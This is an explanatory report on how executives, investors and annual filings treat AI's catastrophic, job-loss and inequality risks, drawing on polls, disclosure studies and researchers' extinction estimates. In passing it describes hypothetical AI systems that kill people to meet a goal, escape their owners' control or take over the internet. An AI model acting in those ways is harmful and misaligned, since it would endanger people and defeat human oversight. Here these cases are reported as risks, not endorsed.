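# How companies and investors weigh the existential, employment and inequality risks of advanced AI

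## Three kinds of harm and how they reach a company's decisions

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, put large numbers of people out of work, and widen the gap between those who gain from it and those who lose. These three harms concern business because some companies build the most capable systems, others decide how much work to hand over to them, and investors fund both. How executives and investors respond to a harm depends partly on whether they believe in it and partly on who would suffer from it. A chief executive can sincerely believe a technology is dangerous and still have sound commercial reasons to continue with it.

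### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and the wording mattered a great deal to Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, the companies' partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so they needed a way to determine when it had. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), traces how that test changed. A 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported the following year, defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100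 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify AGI. The clause appears to have ended in April 2026, when Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments to it would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The same system can pass a profit-based test of AGI and fail an ability-based one, or the reverse. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ability, requiring an AGI to match a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. It splits human cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition requires parity in every ability, so a system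 that beats most adults elsewhere can fail because of one deep gap. A firm might still replace half its staff with software that fails the test, because the score, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, does not directly predict automation.

Transformative AI is AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, whether or not it counts as AGI. Some economists define it much more narrowly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) limits the term to AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help, which would end the need for human labour. AI that doubled economic growth and left most people in work would meet the first definition but not the second. The "p(doom)" in the paper's title is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar disaster.

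As of late 2026, the best models work as agents that carry out long tasks alone or in teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Methods for making them behave as their developers intend remain imperfect. Some writers argue that AGI is already here, though AI has not yet caused the economic upheaval that would make it transformative.

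### Catastrophe, job loss and inequality

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage. It includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) describes a system tasked with eradicating cancer that calculates that the most efficient method is to kill everyone with a genetic predisposition to the disease. The harm would come from a goal that omits something the system's owners took for granted, not from malice. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, the psychologist Mandel (2023) adds that humanity could survive a disaster but be left with a permanently much worse future.

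The number of people whose work AI can do overstates how many would be badly hurt by job loss. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a study by Manning and Aguirre that counted 7.2 million American workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to find other work, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Many other highly exposed workers seem able to adapt well. The figure does not predict that the 7.2 million will lose their jobs.

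Inequality can grow even if nobody is laid off. If output rises while pay stands still, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls, and the gains go to owners of capital. Inequality can also grow between countries. Agrawal and colleagues summarise Athey and Morton's analysis of countries that import their AI from a few dominant suppliers. AI can displace some workers in those countries, and the suppliers' monopoly prices can then reduce what everyone's wages will buy. In their model, adopting AI can leave a country poorer even though it raises productivity.

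### The other meaning of "existential"

Business writers also call a threat existential when it might put a company out of business, even if it doesn't endanger humanity. This is business disruption, in which a firm loses its market or business model to a new technology or to rivals who use it. According to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls*, the research firm Gartner found in 2026 that 28% of chief executives surveyed thought transactional revenue was most at risk from AI, since AI agents could bypass the middlemen who now collect it. A travel agent, for example, could go bankrupt this way.

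The two meanings are easy to confuse in survey reports. In early February 2026 the Conference Board, a business research group, and the Business Council, an association of chief executives, surveyed 142 CEOs. Sixty per cent named AI or new technology as a top concern, as Axios reported in *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). The poll does not support the headline in the magazine Inc. Arabia, *60 Percent Of CEOs Fear AI More Than War, Economic Turmoil, Or Cyber Threats*. The three leading answers in the previous quarter had drawn 59%, 56% and 53%, so respondents could evidently pick several, and a CEO who named AI may have been just as worried about war. According to the Inc. Arabia article, the CEOs feared spending too little on AI and falling behind, or spending too much and getting nothing for it. CIO Dive reported that the share planning to raise capital spending rose from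 22% to 35% over the same quarter.

By contrast, more than half of the AI researchers in a November 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Both groups worry about AI, but fear of catastrophe is a reason to slow down, while fear of being overtaken is a reason to speed up. Anyone who combines the two as "concern about AI" will misjudge what companies are about to do.

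Even technical-sounding phrases can mislead. The consultancy BCG (2026) asked 2,360 executives for their top three worries about AI, and 41% chose "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions". Safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer stop a system. But the answer ranked between data privacy (53%) and regulatory compliance (39%), and most of the executives who chose it were probably thinking of a tool whose output they cannot explain to a customer or an auditor.

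The word "existential" is ambiguous in company filings too. A newspaper group's annual report might describe AI search as an existential threat to its business, while an AI developer might use the same word for a threat to human existence. A researcher who counts filings with "AI" and "existential" in the same paragraph would count both. The extinction sense does occur, notably in the 2026 share prospectus of the AI developer Anthropic, but a researcher has to read the sentence to know which sense a company means.

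### Risks to the firm and risks from the firm

US law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. Companies describe these risks in a section called "risk factors", which exists to protect shareholders. Harm to outsiders belongs there if it might lead to a lawsuit, ban or boycott against the company. Otherwise, the company can leave it out.

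An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Suppose a dye works saves $100,000 a year by emptying its waste into a river, and the fishery downstream loses $300,000 of catch. The owners of the dye works profit from this, so they continue, although the two businesses together are $200,000 worse off. This can happen without anyone being ignorant or malicious. If a court makes the dye works compensate the fishery, the owners "internalise" the cost and stop.

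Catastrophic risk from AI closely fits the pattern of an externality. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares and whatever they suffer along with everyone else, while the rest of humanity bears the remaining harm, which later calculations show to be enormous. Job loss fits less neatly. When an insurer replaces claims handlers with software, part of the pay they lose becomes profit or cheaper policies. That part is a transfer, which matters a great deal for inequality but is not an externality in the stricter sense. The externality is the harm to third parties, such as the cost of unemployment benefits and the lost custom in a town that depended on the office.

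The distinction affects how fast a society should want AI to spread. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption of a transformative technology can be best for society when its harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear all of them. A firm that bears only part of the harm would rationally adopt the technology faster than everyone else would like.

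### From belief to decision

A harm has to pass through several stages before it changes what a company does: belief, disclosure, valuation, incentive and decision. The chief executive of the insurer discussed earlier believes that software will soon do half the claims work. In its annual report, the insurer discloses the danger of a botched installation, since that could hurt shareholders, but may not mention the claims handlers. Finance staff put a value on the wages saved and the severance owed. A fuller valuation would include months of unemployment, and for extinction it would need a figure for human lives, which no company's accounts contain. The insurer's incentive is the part of that value that it would gain or lose itself. It then decides whether to cut jobs, retrain people, wait or buy more software.

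The chain from a harm to a company's decision can break at any point. Last year the accounting firm KPMG found that 35% of chief executives worldwide planned AI-related workforce reductions in some areas within two to five years, according to Axios's *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). These executives were predicting what their own companies would do, and plans change. A decision also doesn't reveal the belief behind it. For example, an insurer may dismiss people because premiums fell, but blame AI because it sounds more modern.

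### How researchers have sorted the harms

Two systematic reviews, which search databases by fixed rules and report what they exclude, show how academics divide up the subject. McLean and colleagues searched three databases in August 2020 for peer-reviewed journal articles on the risks of AGI. They found 136 and kept 16, including a few from the bibliographies of others. From these they drew six categories:

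- AGI removing itself from its owners' control
- AGI with unsafe goals, whether people supply them or it develops them
- the development of unsafe AGI, including through a race to be first
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management, meaning weak laws and risk procedures
- existential risks

The list mixes causes with outcomes, since it includes both extinction and the race to be first, which is one way extinction could happen. It has no separate category for unemployment or inequality, although one of the 16 articles reported a survey of people's views on AGI's effect on 12 professions. Half of the articles were philosophical discussions. McLean and colleagues complain that most of the literature never describes what the AGI can do or what its task is, which an ordinary risk assessment needs before it can start. They also left out conference papers, where computer scientists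 publish much of their work, so more research existed at the time than the 16 articles suggest.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) has a wider scope. Its three reviewers narrowed 1,781 documents, many of them duplicates, to 86, from which they compiled 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. "Systemic" here follows the European Union's AI Act and means a large-scale threat to society. Investors may misread the word, because in finance it refers to the collapse of a whole financial system. Job loss and wealth inequality share one category, "Economy", with financial instability and the exploitation of workers. Catastrophic risks fall under several categories, chiefly "Control", "Warfare" and "Irreversible change". The sources of risk include business conduct, in the form of development races and winner-take-all competition.

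The reviewers liken most of these harms to climate change and other externalities, which build up slowly and rarely have a single culprit. They list the categories alphabetically and do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible, so a company can use the taxonomy to see which risks scholars have discussed, but not to decide which to worry about first.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

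A filing shows that, on a certain date, a company and its lawyers thought a warning was worth including. Companies can be sued for omitting a material risk and lose little by adding one, so the filing is much weaker evidence of how likely the directors think the event is.

Polls record what people are willing to tell a pollster, and their answers about extinction can't be checked. Mandel reports a 2023 study in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the 0.38% given by "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. There are no past cases to show which group is closer.

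Economic models show what follows from their assumptions. The economists in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce were told to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI exists. One of them, Restrepo, concludes that labour's share of income would then approach zero, even if people keep some economic role. This is a strong result, but it describes a hypothetical economy and is not evidence that the real economy is moving towards it.

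Market prices reflect beliefs that investors back with money, but different beliefs can move prices the same way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of very fast growth and fear of extinction should both push real interest rates up, because people who expect to be rich or to die have less reason to save. A rise in rates alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expect rapid growth or fear extinction.

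Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect. If a researcher warns a randomly chosen half of a group of managers about AI, and that half then makes different choices from the rest, the warning caused the difference. But the choices are usually hypothetical or small, and a manager who chooses to delay a project on a questionnaire doesn't risk losing ground to a competitor.

Consultancies and software sellers reach executives whom academics seldom can, and their surveys are often the only recent ones, but they also tend to sell products or services that address the problems they report. Fortune (2025) reported that 74% of chief executives thought they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver measurable results from AI. Dataiku, which commissioned the poll, sells AI software to companies. The business-services firm Vistra found that half of US executives ranked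 AI implementation as a top business risk. In Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Anxiety Deemed Top Business Risk in 2026*, Vistra's spokesman said that companies now fear falling behind in AI more than an economic slowdown. Such surveys are decent evidence that executives are under pressure to adopt AI, but they also create some of that pressure.

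## What executives say they fear from AI

### The Yale poll of 2023

In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, asked 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, whether AI could destroy humanity. According to Egan's CNN article *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, 8% said it could happen in five years, 34% said ten, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried". People still quote the combined figure of 42%, partly because later polls of chief executives have mostly asked about other things.

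Forty-two per cent of the 119 respondents is about 50 people, and the respondents weren't a random sample. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) notes that the summit was by invitation only. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* describes an online gathering of more than 250 leaders from business, government, academia and entertainment. Who attends can greatly change a result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median probability of about 50% to AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. AI researchers had given 5% when Grace and colleagues asked them a very similar question in 2023. Differences in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of that gap, but the Harvard audience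 had also chosen to attend.

The word "could" is a bigger problem, because an executive who puts the odds at one in a million can truthfully say that AI could destroy humanity, and so can one who thinks it more likely than not. The reported answers also include no obvious option for someone who expects the danger in thirty years. Journalists then used stronger wording. Chief Executive wrote that 42% "expected it might" happen. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) said that a large number believed AI "will destroy humanity", and called the 42% a "vast majority" in its subheading.

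Two other questions in the poll make the answers harder to read as fear. In one, 58% said that people were not overstating the potential catastrophe from AI. If everyone answered all the questions, at least 16% of the sample said both this and that AI could never destroy humanity. They may have had a lesser catastrophe in mind. In the other, 87% said that the opportunity from AI was not overstated. At least 29% of the sample therefore believed both that AI could destroy humanity and that it had commercial promise, which is more than two-thirds of those who thought it could destroy humanity. The published results don't connect any answer to a decision, such as delaying a project or cutting a budget.

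### What chief executives have told pollsters since

By the June 2025 summit, Sonnenfeld's institute was asking chief executives whether hype had led to overinvestment in AI. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*, report that 60% of those polled did not think it had, while the other 40% had serious concerns and expected a correction. More than 150 chief executives contributed to the discussion. Safety fears came up too, but some speakers doubted that the technology was powerful enough to justify them. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, said that AGI was "just not close" and that AI models weren't ready for "long chains of activity", a judgement that soon became outdated.

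Chief executives also fear for their own jobs. Half of the 640 surveyed by the consultancy BCG for its 2026 report thought their job stability depended on getting AI right that year, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). For fear of falling behind, companies in the survey were doubling their AI investment from one year to the next and did not plan to cut back even if the year's projects failed to pay off.

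The Conference Board and the Business Council ran the most recent large poll soon after a very public argument about extinction from AI. They surveyed 131 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 21 September and 5 October 2026. Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, reports that 94% named cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. Worries about AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics had all risen sharply in three months. The share expecting the economy to get worse rose from 19% to 41%, but most kept their spending plans.

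By contrast, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that month that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Conference Board's survey is about business conditions, and chief executives answer it on behalf of their companies, so their answers don't show that they care less about survival than other people do. Cybersecurity is a natural answer because hackers can hurt one company and leave its competitors alone, whereas extinction would hurt every company at once and a retailer or a bank can do very little about it.

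### AI in the risk rankings

In two annual surveys, larger groups compare AI with other dangers. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers risks to the world and draws on over 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society, so only some respondents are executives. Allianz (2026), a large insurer, surveyed 3,338 risk management experts from 97 countries and territories about risks to companies for its Risk Barometer. Both reports came out in January 2026, before that autumn's argument about extinction.

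| Risk | World Economic Forum, next two years | World Economic Forum, next ten years | Allianz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30th of 33 | 5th | 2nd |
| Cyberattack | 6th | 8th | 1st |
| Inequality | 7th | 7th | outside the top eight |
| Unemployment or lack of opportunity | 13th | outside the top ten | outside the top eight |
| New laws and regulation | – | – | 4th |

AI ranks second in the Allianz survey and thirtieth in the World Economic Forum's because the surveys ask about different things. The Allianz category gives implementation challenges, liability and misinformation as examples, and a risk manager whose company has just installed an AI system probably has to deal with all three. The Forum's category is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which could include both a biased hiring tool and human extinction. The Forum's analysts say its two-year rank may be low because respondents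 think these outcomes are still distant, or because they count them under another heading, such as war or misinformation, which ranks second in the same survey.

In the World Economic Forum's survey, AI ranks eighth when respondents choose the single top risk for 2026, thirtieth for severity over two years and fifth for severity over ten. Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose AI as the top risk for 2026. The rise from thirtieth to fifth is more informative because it is the largest of any of the 33 risks. These leaders and experts mostly expect serious harm from AI to come after the period a company's budget covers.

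Neither ranking has a separate category for catastrophe caused by AI, so a respondent who fears extinction has to vote for "AI", as does one who fears a lawsuit over a chatbot. The World Economic Forum lists job loss and inequality separately from AI. Someone who thinks AI will cause mass unemployment could therefore reasonably vote under either heading, and the ranks don't show how many people blame AI for the inequality they fear.

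In the Allianz results, job loss appears mainly as something companies do. The insurer asked 1,084 of its respondents how their companies were dealing with the effect of automation on their workforce. Forty-nine per cent said retraining, 45% said reshaping roles, and 40% said they were eliminating low-skilled roles and replacing them with high-skilled ones. Only a third put governance of the ethical side of automation, including privacy and job displacement, among their top three priorities. A survey of corporate risks will tend to miss redundancies that save the company money. (Executives' forecasts of their own headcount are a separate kind of evidence.)

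Respondents described the risks of AI as operational, legal and reputational. The operational risks include "failed or misaligned systems". Safety researchers use "misaligned" for an AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, but here it is listed with business interruption and errors in automated workflows. Of these experts, 44% thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and 19% thought the opposite.

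AI rose to second in the 2026 Allianz survey, having never ranked higher than tenth before. The rise mostly reflects a change in attention, not damage to companies. Allianz's *AI Risk* acknowledges that few AI-related losses have been clearly confirmed and that, on claims alone, AI would not yet rank among the main causes of loss. Risk managers may still be right to worry before the claims arrive, since their job is to anticipate losses.

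### What AI developers' leaders and staff say

People inside the AI companies speak much more directly about extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put his p(doom) at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Sonnenfeld and Henriques quote the upper figure as the chance that AI will go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave many people alive. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", but gave no odds.

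In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The controversy grew much larger when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

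Others then gave their own figures, several of which Klainerman (2026) collects in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

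Averaging these estimates makes little sense because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year (0.99^10 ≈ 0.9), while Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year (0.67^3 ≈ 0.3). Williams's yearly risk is therefore about thirty times as high, although 70% is only seven times 10%. Irving's estimate has no stated period, so it can't be converted to a yearly risk. Williams was also describing a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, so he may think the real odds are much lower.

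These people also aren't typical of AI researchers, although many of their colleagues are worried too. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the researchers at AI companies. The company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models. But people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are also more likely to take a job building it or making it safe, and the interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes.

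The form of the question matters here as much as it did at Yale. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and existential risk was not the dominant worry. This is consistent with the 5% median, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The November 2026 survey reported by Sandle showed that researchers were still not content with the pace of work.

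### Marketing or understatement

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about doom because it makes their products sound impressive. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, while accepting that the risks may be real. He points out that AI is extremely expensive, that its business model is unproven, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. Warnings of extinction suggest to investors that their money is buying something extraordinarily powerful, and might also convince office workers that AI can handle everyday tasks such as email. He notes that Elon Musk and others issued similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment.

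Coxon had anticipated this. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is decent evidence that he meant it, but it doesn't refute Serazio's claim that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Refuting that claim would require showing that the warnings cost the companies more than they bring in.

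Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so when companies pay for publicity, they choose to look helpful. Frightening people also invites regulation, and 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a spoof of the risk factors in a share prospectus, lists employees' freedom to post on social media as a danger to the company because it brings political scrutiny. A few weeks later, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its real prospectus. Some investors may still hear such warnings as a promise of power, but Serazio offers no evidence that a warning has ever raised a company's valuation.

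The companies are also accused of the opposite, understating the danger. Coxon accused them of recklessness, and some staff estimates are well above the top of Amodei's range. But it's hard to argue that the chief executives have kept quiet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Later that month he and Altman told world leaders that AI could outpace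 humanity's ability to control it, as Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Critics can still object that the companies keep building AI while warning of its dangers.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thought both sides of this argument were worrying about a fantasy. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor reports that he compared AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because it hadn't been invented, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. If an AI system turns out to be unsafe, he said, "you just don't build it". His argument depends on people discovering the danger while they can still stop. Engineers could watch a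 jet engine fail on a test stand and then improve it, but Amodei and Coxon fear an AI failure that nobody could contain in time to learn from it.

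## AI risks in companies' annual reports

US listed companies file their annual reports on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. A misleading statement in these reports can lead to a lawsuit, whereas executives face little legal risk when they answer surveys. Researchers studying companies' concerns about AI usually start with the reports' risk factors section.

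### Why companies warn about so much

An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to disclose material risks. The SEC can bring charges over misleading statements, and shareholders can sue. The SEC has declined to write separate disclosure rules for AI (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026), so each company has to judge which AI risks are material.

The SEC first recommended warnings of this kind in 1964, for speculative shares, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. It extended them to annual reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, a commissioner then and now the SEC's chair, recalled in February 2026 that regulators had expected the warnings to fill "two or three pages", Mondaq reports. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, by Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, found that they averaged 13.7 pages at 434 companies in the S&P 500, an index of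 about 500 of the largest US listed companies. The average was 12.2 pages before the SEC changed the rule in 2020 to make the warnings shorter and less generic.

Kingsley and colleagues think companies may list even very general risks partly because a law protects them from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they gave investors a "meaningful cautionary statement". For example, a retailer might tell investors that an AI ordering system will raise profits, but warn that its AI might not work as intended. If the system then orders far too much stock, the retailer's lawyers can point to the warning. Ready-made wording is also easy to find. The law firm Cooley, in *The Most Common AI "Risk Factor" Categories*, gives a sample warning that new AI rules "may impose additional compliance burdens".

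A risk warning doesn't protect a company that describes a harm as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of user data. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add a warning before any harm occurs.

### How many companies mention AI

The Conference Board and the data firm ESGAUGE track how many S&P 500 companies disclose AI as a material risk. The share rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2025). The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* put it at 72% for 2025, based on filings available by 15 August. PR Newswire's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (April 2026) gives a higher 2025 figure of 83%, possibly because it includes companies that filed after mid-August.

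In the August 2025 count, 38% of companies cited a risk to their reputation. Forty-five of them warned that AI projects might disappoint, 42 warned of mistakes in tools that customers use, and 24 warned of mishandling private data. Cybersecurity came next at 20%, mostly because AI helps hackers. Forty-one companies mentioned changing regulation, and 24 mentioned intellectual property, such as copyright disputes over the data used to train AI. In two years, the number of companies with an AI warning rose from 14 to 63 in finance and from 5 to 47 in health care.

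Other studies have covered different companies or counted different disclosures. Kingsley and colleagues, at Deloitte and the University of Southern California, looked for any mention of AI in the risk factors of reports from November 2023 to April 2024. *Their capital at risk* (Greaves, 2025), a study for the Autonomy Institute, counted S&P 500 companies that had added or expanded an AI warning within the past year. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched the annual reports of all US listed companies, including very small ones. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) did something similar for British companies.

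| Study | Companies | Reports | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | 2025, to mid-August | A material AI risk | 72% |
| The Conference Board, later release | S&P 500 | 2025 | An AI risk | 83% |
| Kingsley and colleagues | 434 of the S&P 500 | November 2023 to April 2024 | Any mention of AI in a risk factor | 63% |
| Greaves | S&P 500 | Year to July 2025 | A new or longer AI warning | About 75% |
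| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | About 7,000 US companies | Reporting year 2024 | An AI keyword in the risk section | 43% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | 884 UK companies | Published in 2025 | A passage that blames a risk on AI | 41% |

Company size probably explains most of the gap between the S&P 500 and the wider counts. In Britain, 69% of reports from the hundred largest listed companies mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 6% on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. The year also matters, because the figures were rising fast. The distinction between a "material risk" and a "mention" may matter less than it seems, because companies are supposed to list only material risks in the risk section. The Autonomy Institute's figure is the least comparable with the others, because a company that repeated last year's AI warning word for word would be included in the Conference Board's count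 but not in Greaves's.

The studies also disagree about which AI risk companies mention most. Kingsley and colleagues found that over 40% of companies linked AI to cybersecurity and about a quarter to reputation, while the Conference Board found reputation ahead of cybersecurity. The Conference Board's cybersecurity figure was 20% in both 2024 and 2025, so the different years can't explain the disagreement. The two teams probably sorted similar sentences differently. A warning that AI-assisted hackers could steal data and drive customers away fits under either heading, so the order of the two risks is weak evidence of what companies fear most.

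### What the filings say

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the most detailed account of the American filings. They downloaded more than 30,000 annual reports for 2020 to 2024 and searched them for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The search produced over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 sentences. They checked 385 random matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They didn't test how many relevant sentences the search missed, so their totals may be slightly low.

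The share of companies mentioning AI in the risk section of their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the rise after 2022. By 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their own business, while only 7% mentioned it in the business description but not as a risk. Some of the 26% may have real concerns, since a bank or a property company can fear AI-assisted fraud without using much AI itself. The pattern could also result from lawyers copying a warning that had become common.

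To find out what the sentences meant, the researchers read those from 50 companies' 2024 reports. They chose the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Removing headings and empty remarks left 444 sentences. Two researchers separately labelled each one as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, with more than one label allowed, and settled disagreements by discussion. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of sentences, depending on the label.

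Companies most often reported legal and competitive risks, such as the European Union's AI Act, lawsuits, falling behind rivals, and spending heavily on AI for little return. Much of the wording was vague, such as Meta's statement that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". Some companies were more specific. The information technology company Cognizant, for example, explained that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias was costly and could reduce its profit margins. Large technology companies tended to blame societal risks on other people's misuse of AI and rarely discussed their own part in creating them.

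### Job loss, inequality and catastrophe

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no company among the 50 that warned about AI displacing workers or having dangerous capabilities. The closest was one company's warning that they labelled as AI devaluing human effort. But even if 2% of companies warned about job losses, a random sample of 50 would include none of them more than a third of the time. Greaves's larger study also found that risks to jobs "rarely feature". Kingsley and colleagues found 12 companies that mentioned AI in connection with staffing, but those companies feared that they couldn't hire or keep enough people with AI skills.

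Jaworski and Sutton found that 0.3% of British annual reports listed "workforce impacts" as an AI risk in 2020, rising to 8.5% in 2025 and 20.6% of the 339 reports they had for early 2026. Workforce impacts can include more than redundancies, so the share warning about job losses is probably lower. Their software was also much less reliable at identifying types of risk than at detecting AI risk in general, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

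Inequality is harder to find in annual reports. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a list of AI risks from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that puts rising inequality in the same category as declining job quality. None of the 50 companies disclosed a risk in that category. Allmendinger and colleagues used the same list to compare companies' filings with incidents involving AI. For 38 of the 40 incidents in which AI concentrated power or distributed its benefits unfairly, the companies responsible never disclosed that type of risk.

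These statistics can overstate how often companies warn of catastrophe. The MIT list has a single category for "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It included 23 of the 40 companies outside the technology group, but the typical warning was about hackers. Jaworski and Sutton's ten categories don't include extinction or mass death. When they had an AI model create its own labels for about 100 risk passages, it found no themes outside those ten, so extinction was evidently not a common subject.

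The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, which helps to explain why a supermarket might not mention human extinction. An AI developer has more reason to mention it, as Anthropic did in its 2026 share prospectus. Job cuts often save a company money, so it may have no reason to warn shareholders about them.

### Boilerplate and its defenders

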